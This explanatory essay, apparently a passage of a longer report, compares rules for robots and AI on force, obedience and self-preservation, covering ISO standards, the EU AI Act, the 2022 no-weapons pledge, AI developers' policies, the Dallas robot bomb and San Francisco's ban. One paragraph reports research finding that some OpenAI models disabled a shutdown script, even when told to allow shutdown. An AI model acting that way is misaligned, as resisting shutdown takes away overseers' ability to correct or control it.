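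3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and in keeping with the other two laws.

Murphy and Woods's laws are a non-binding academic proposal. The second law departs furthest from Asimov, whose robots took orders from people in general. Under it, a robot could ignore a hacker completely, and could politely ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request.

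In *Want responsible robotics* (2009), an Ohio State University press release, Woods illustrates the third law with a robot that should not drive off a ledge "unless a human needs the robot to drive off the ledge". A remote operator may be tired and sees the ledge late through a camera, so a robot that waits for permission to brake could fall. Engineers have known since the 1960s how to make software block dangerous moves until the operator explicitly insists. Murphy and Woods were puzzled that many expensive robots, including those for armies and bomb squads, still lacked this protection. They suspected that buyers did not want to pay for the extra sensors.

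They also complained that civilian designers did not yet make it standard for a robot to return home after losing its signal, or to stop after losing GPS. The Pentagon's 2012 directive would later address the lost-signal problem for weapons.

### Safety standards and the EU AI Act

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for robots. ISO 10218, last revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal-care robots, such as machines that fetch objects or help people walk. Both exclude military robots and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but following such standards can help a manufacturer show that it meets EU machinery law.

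The industrial standard deals with obedience through switches. When a technician steps inside a robot's fence to teach it a new movement, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while she holds a three-position switch halfway down. If she lets go, or clenches her hand in fright, the robot stops. While she has control, nobody can start the robot from another panel, but anybody close enough can press the emergency stop.

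The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, though its duties take effect in stages. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control, so that it halts in a safe state. The system must also resist outsiders' attempts to change how it works. The Act's list of banned practices does not include arming a robot.

The Act does not cover AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or uses them. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so if a police force borrows an army's surveillance system, the Act applies to the police use. A European army's robots are still subject to national and international law and, if the European Defence Fund helps pay for them, to that fund's condition of human control.

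### The 2022 pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 six companies promised in an open letter not to arm their advanced, general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists the signatories as Boston Dynamics (which makes the robot dog Spot), Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. In the letter, which ANYbotics carries as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the companies also made a commercial argument, that armed robots would damage public trust in the whole technology.

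The companies' letter is non-binding, as Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots* says, but that headline overstates the pledge. The companies did not promise to stop selling unarmed robots to armies, and they wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

The promise to check what customers intend to do applies only "when possible", a phrase Military Times (2022) singled out as a reason for scepticism. A few months before the letter, a video showed a Unitree robot firing a weapon, reportedly the work of a Russian hoverbike manufacturer.

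Such a promise has not kept weapons off Unitree's robots. Chinese state television has shown a modified Unitree robot firing an assault rifle, and in September 2023 US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1, as Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use. The Pentagon added the company to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *American Companies & Governments Should Cut Ties* (2026). In an earlier letter, the committee wrote that Chinese officers had confirmed a combat role for a rifle-carrying Unitree robot in a 2024 exercise with Cambodia.

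The committee is campaigning against these companies, and none of this proves that Unitree itself fitted a weapon. But a company that sells robot dogs for $1,600 each can hardly investigate every buyer, so the pledge would probably have failed even if Unitree had tried to keep it.

### AI developers' rules on obedience and shutdown

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026. The companies use these documents in training and can change them at any time, so the documents have no more legal force than any other company policy.

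OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from the business that built the application, then the user's. If a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, a customer cannot cancel that instruction. Anthropic uses a similar order but expects Claude to apply more judgement. Both companies want their models to refuse seriously harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons of mass destruction.

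Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may act as a conscientious objector and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to avoid shutdown or retraining. Anthropic reasons that because training is imperfect, a model could end up with bad values without anybody noticing, and the mistake might become permanent if the model could also block its own correction. OpenAI likewise forbids its models to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own.

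A published rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models had disabled a script meant to shut them down, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models but not some specialised ones, so it may not describe the version of Claude that an army uses.

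### The three questions side by side

| Rules | Legal force | Use of force | Obedience | Self-preservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK principles (2010) | None | No robots made mainly to kill, except for national security | A human is responsible for every robot | Owners may protect robots, but not by arming them |
| Murphy and Woods (2009) | None | Highest safety and ethical standards before deployment | Depends on each person's role | Required, with smooth handover of control |
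| ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Reduce the risk of injury | In manual mode, one person controls an industrial robot, but anyone can stop it | No general duty, since safety of people comes first |
| Pledge by six companies (2022) | None | No weapons on general-purpose robots | Customer checks "when possible" | Not covered |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding, with military use excluded | No specific rule on armed robots | Human overseers can interrupt high-risk systems | Resistance to tampering |
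| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | Company policy | Refuse seriously harmful requests | Company first, then business customer, then user | No resisting shutdown |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding on the Pentagon | Lethal force permitted, with senior review for some weapons | Trained operators, within the commander's limits | Resistance to tampering, but no general duty to survive |

Civilian and military rules on the use of force have different purposes. When a factory robot detects something it does not recognise, it can stop, and the owner loses some production. A weapon that always stopped when in doubt would be safe but of little use, so the directive does not require the lowest possible risk. Better sensors would make both machines safer for bystanders, but they would not make the rules more alike, because only the weapon is meant to strike people.

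The civilian rules do not follow Asimov closely either. None of them requires a robot to rescue people from harm, which is half of his First Law. Singer is right that military robots break the First Law, but most civilian rule-makers, with Sharkey as an exception, accept that armies will have lethal machines and leave those machines to other rules.

Civilian machines, like military ones, don't take orders from just anyone, and tying obedience to a person's role is ordinary engineering. The technician's robot ignores commands from other panels, and the shop's chatbot ignores some customers' instructions. A factory owner would not want a robot to take orders from a competitor, just as Singer would not want his robot to take orders from bin Laden.

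The main difference between civilian and military rules is who may stop the robot. Civilian engineers make stopping the easiest command to give, because an unnecessary stop does little harm and a missed one could kill someone. Any visitor to a factory can press the emergency button. On a battlefield, an enemy could use such a button to disable the robot, so armies have to restrict who can stop it.

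Civilian and military attitudes to refusal are also diverging. AI developers train models to turn down some requests from legitimate users, which resembles the exception in Asimov's Second Law for orders that would harm a human. A civilian customer may accept such a refusal as good behaviour, but the Pentagon wants suppliers to allow every lawful use and could treat it as a defect.

Asimov's Third Law combines two kinds of self-preservation: avoiding accidents, such as the fall from the ledge, and resisting the people in charge. No civilian or military rule in the table permits resistance of this kind. Murphy and Woods want a robot to protect itself partly because nobody can take control of a wrecked one.

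Armies also need robots to protect themselves if they expect to use them again, but they can drop this requirement for a cheap drone on a one-way flight. Military rules can also allow more armed self-defence than the UK principles. The British group did not want owners to arm a robot even with a taser for its own protection, while the American directive lets a supervised autonomous gun defend an uncrewed boat against equipment without senior review. A military robot may therefore have less protection than a civilian one or much more, depending on its cost and what it carries.

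### The Dallas robot bomb

Police forces use military technology under civilian law, so they are a good test of where military rules end and civilian rules begin. Singer noted in 2009 that the Department of Homeland Security was already flying six Predator drones to patrol the border.

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers in Dallas. He then took cover in a parking garage and threatened to kill more. Police chief David Brown had officers attach plastic explosive to a Remotec Andros bomb-disposal robot, drive it close to Johnson and detonate the explosive (Carpenter, 2023, *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*). The blast killed Johnson. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally* (2018) reports that this was the first time an American police department had used a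 robot this way.

The robot may have been military surplus. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* says it came from the 1033 programme, through which the Pentagon passes spare equipment to police. Fortune (2016) gives a less certain account, because Dallas had bought surplus robots for $10,000 each but had also planned in 2008 to buy one for up to $207,671.

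None of the civilian rules would have stopped the police. The UK principles did not apply in Texas, and they concern what a robot is designed for, which in this case was bomb disposal. The pledge did not exist yet, and it exempts technologies that governments already use to uphold the law. Officers chose the target, drove the robot and set off the charge, so it was not autonomous, and Directive 3000.09 would not have required senior review even if it had covered police.

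Brown said his officers had improvised the plan in about 15 or 20 minutes. The department's 12 pages of training material on the robot, which MuckRock obtained, contain no sign that anyone had considered using it as a weapon. The officers apparently had no written rule on when a robot bomb was justified, who could approve it or how far away other people had to be.

Arkin argues for robots that don't protect themselves because they can wait before using force. The police had such a robot but used it to kill Johnson instead of waiting. They could perhaps have sent it in with a camera and a telephone, or with tear gas, and risked only the robot. But Johnson had already killed five people and said he would continue, and the police could not be sure that he would stay in the garage. The danger to everyone else was a reason to act even though no officer had to approach him, so in such a case a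 robot changes how police use deadly force more than whether they may use it.

CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that a grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018. Dallas prosecutors must put every police shooting before a grand jury. The decision settled the officers' criminal liability in this case but set no rule for other police forces.

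### San Francisco's reversal and later laws

A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires elected officials to approve police policies for certain equipment, including ground robots, so San Francisco had to write a rule for its police robots. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots to apply potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. Police chief William Scott called this "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

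The police wanted to be able to attach explosives to the robots, as Dallas had done, but did not plan to mount guns on them. After protests, the supervisors reversed themselves the following week. They banned lethal use for now and sent the question back to a committee, which could still propose allowing it in limited cases, according to OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022).

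The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* now states the ban in one sentence: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Only assigned operators who have completed six weeks of FBI training may control the robots, and the department must log every deployment. On obedience, these rules are close to what the Pentagon requires for its weapons.

The rule restricts only how officers use the machines, whose hardware would allow lethal use. The city's inventory includes the Talon, the model that the US Army turned into SWORDS by adding a machine gun. The police also have two "pan disrupters", steel tubes of water that a robot can carry and fire with a shotgun shell to break open a suspicious package. Such a device could presumably injure a person at close range. The protection therefore depends on the policy and on officers following it.

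The policy has lasted longer than "for now" suggested. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026) records that the supervisors voted 11 to 0 on 30 June 2026 to authorise continued use of the equipment. According to a presentation by the San Francisco Police Department, it had 17 ground robots and deployed only small throwable ones in 2025, seven times in all. So the ban has hardly restricted the department so far, but those figures can't be used to predict whether it would survive another siege like the one in Dallas.

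Rules elsewhere in the United States are patchy. Ohio's House Bill 251, which the governor signed in 2026, prohibits police from using drones armed with lethal weapons (McGowan, *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*). The law covers uncrewed aircraft, so it appears not to apply to a ground robot like the one in Dallas.

A Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would go further and ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots, with criminal penalties and a right for victims to sue. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* lists exceptions for federal defence work, the National Guard and defence contractors. Police could also use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat. Depending on how a court read it, the emergency exception might allow police to kill a suspect with a robot, as they did in Dallas.

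Boston Dynamics supports the Massachusetts effort, along with the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and an industry association. The company wants to protect the public and bring stability to a new market. An earlier Senate version, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), was still with the Committee on Ways and Means on 30 June 2026. There is no confirmed report that either version passed before the formal session ended a month later.

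Campaigners think time is short. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in June, Guariglia said that the country lacked substantial regulation of armed police robots. His *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026), written after the Geneva talks in November, sets out what a ban should contain.

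### Whether military money shapes civilian machines

If armies pay for much of robotics research, their priorities might end up in machines everybody uses. The best-documented recent case is the robot dog. Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories, including the University of Pennsylvania, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston Dynamics. In 2016 the Pennsylvania researchers removed the heavy central gearbox and put motors in the robot's legs, which helped it sense and respond to the ground. MIT built on this work in Mini Cheetah, a small robot it presented in 2019.

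The researchers published their results openly, and Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had cited both groups' earlier work in his 2016 master's thesis. Ben Katz, who helped to build Mini Cheetah, told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go series matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently. Some of the Americans have a stake in the dispute, especially Gavin Kenneally, whose company Ghost Robotics competes with Unitree. But the thesis is good evidence that the Americans' ideas reached Wang. Another MIT researcher, who thinks Unitree copied the design, also credits the company with the engineering that made mass production possible.

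Those ideas were about motors and legs, so a family that buys a Go2 gets a walking mechanism that the US Army helped pay for, but no military rules on force, obedience or self-preservation. The robot can carry a rifle as easily as a camera, and military funding made it better at crossing rough ground, which also makes it more useful to anyone who wants to arm it.

The technology then returned to the military in a cheaper form. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60, mostly to military and government customers, at more than $165,000 each, roughly a hundred times the $1,600 price of Unitree's Go2. In 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from buy-American rules to buy two Go2s because it could not find enough satisfactory American alternatives. It is unknown whether the Army bought them. Ghost builds the Vision 60 for harsh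 conditions, so the two robots are not equivalent, but an army could lose many Go2s before the cost mattered. In this case, the civilian market may have done more than any military requirement to make a robot expendable.

Civilian self-driving cars also inherited people and methods from a military programme. DARPA held races for driverless vehicles from 2004 to 2007, after Congress had set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team that won in 2005, later led Google's self-driving car project. Makers of the civilian cars had to meet road-safety rules and protect passengers, and they did not propose selling expendable vehicles.

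Rules have also moved between military and civilian robotics. DARPA built Sea Hunter to follow the collision regulations that apply to merchant ships. In the other direction, the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the research alliance that supported Woods's contribution to the laws of responsible robotics. Military money therefore helped produce a civilian code under which people are responsible and robots should protect themselves. This suggests that such funding does not always move robots away from Asimov's laws.

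The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" could affect civilian AI more directly. A company that trains one model for all its customers might remove some refusals to keep a military contract, and its civilian customers would also get the more compliant model. Suppliers can avoid this by making separate versions, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but that costs money, and a small company might not do it.

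In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment in the United States, banned imports of future models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, including Unitree's. The ban was partly a response to how armies had used earlier models, and for now it will leave Americans with fewer new cheap robot dogs to choose from. According to Martina, most of the experts who spoke to Reuters supported the ban but doubted that it would be enough to build an American industry.
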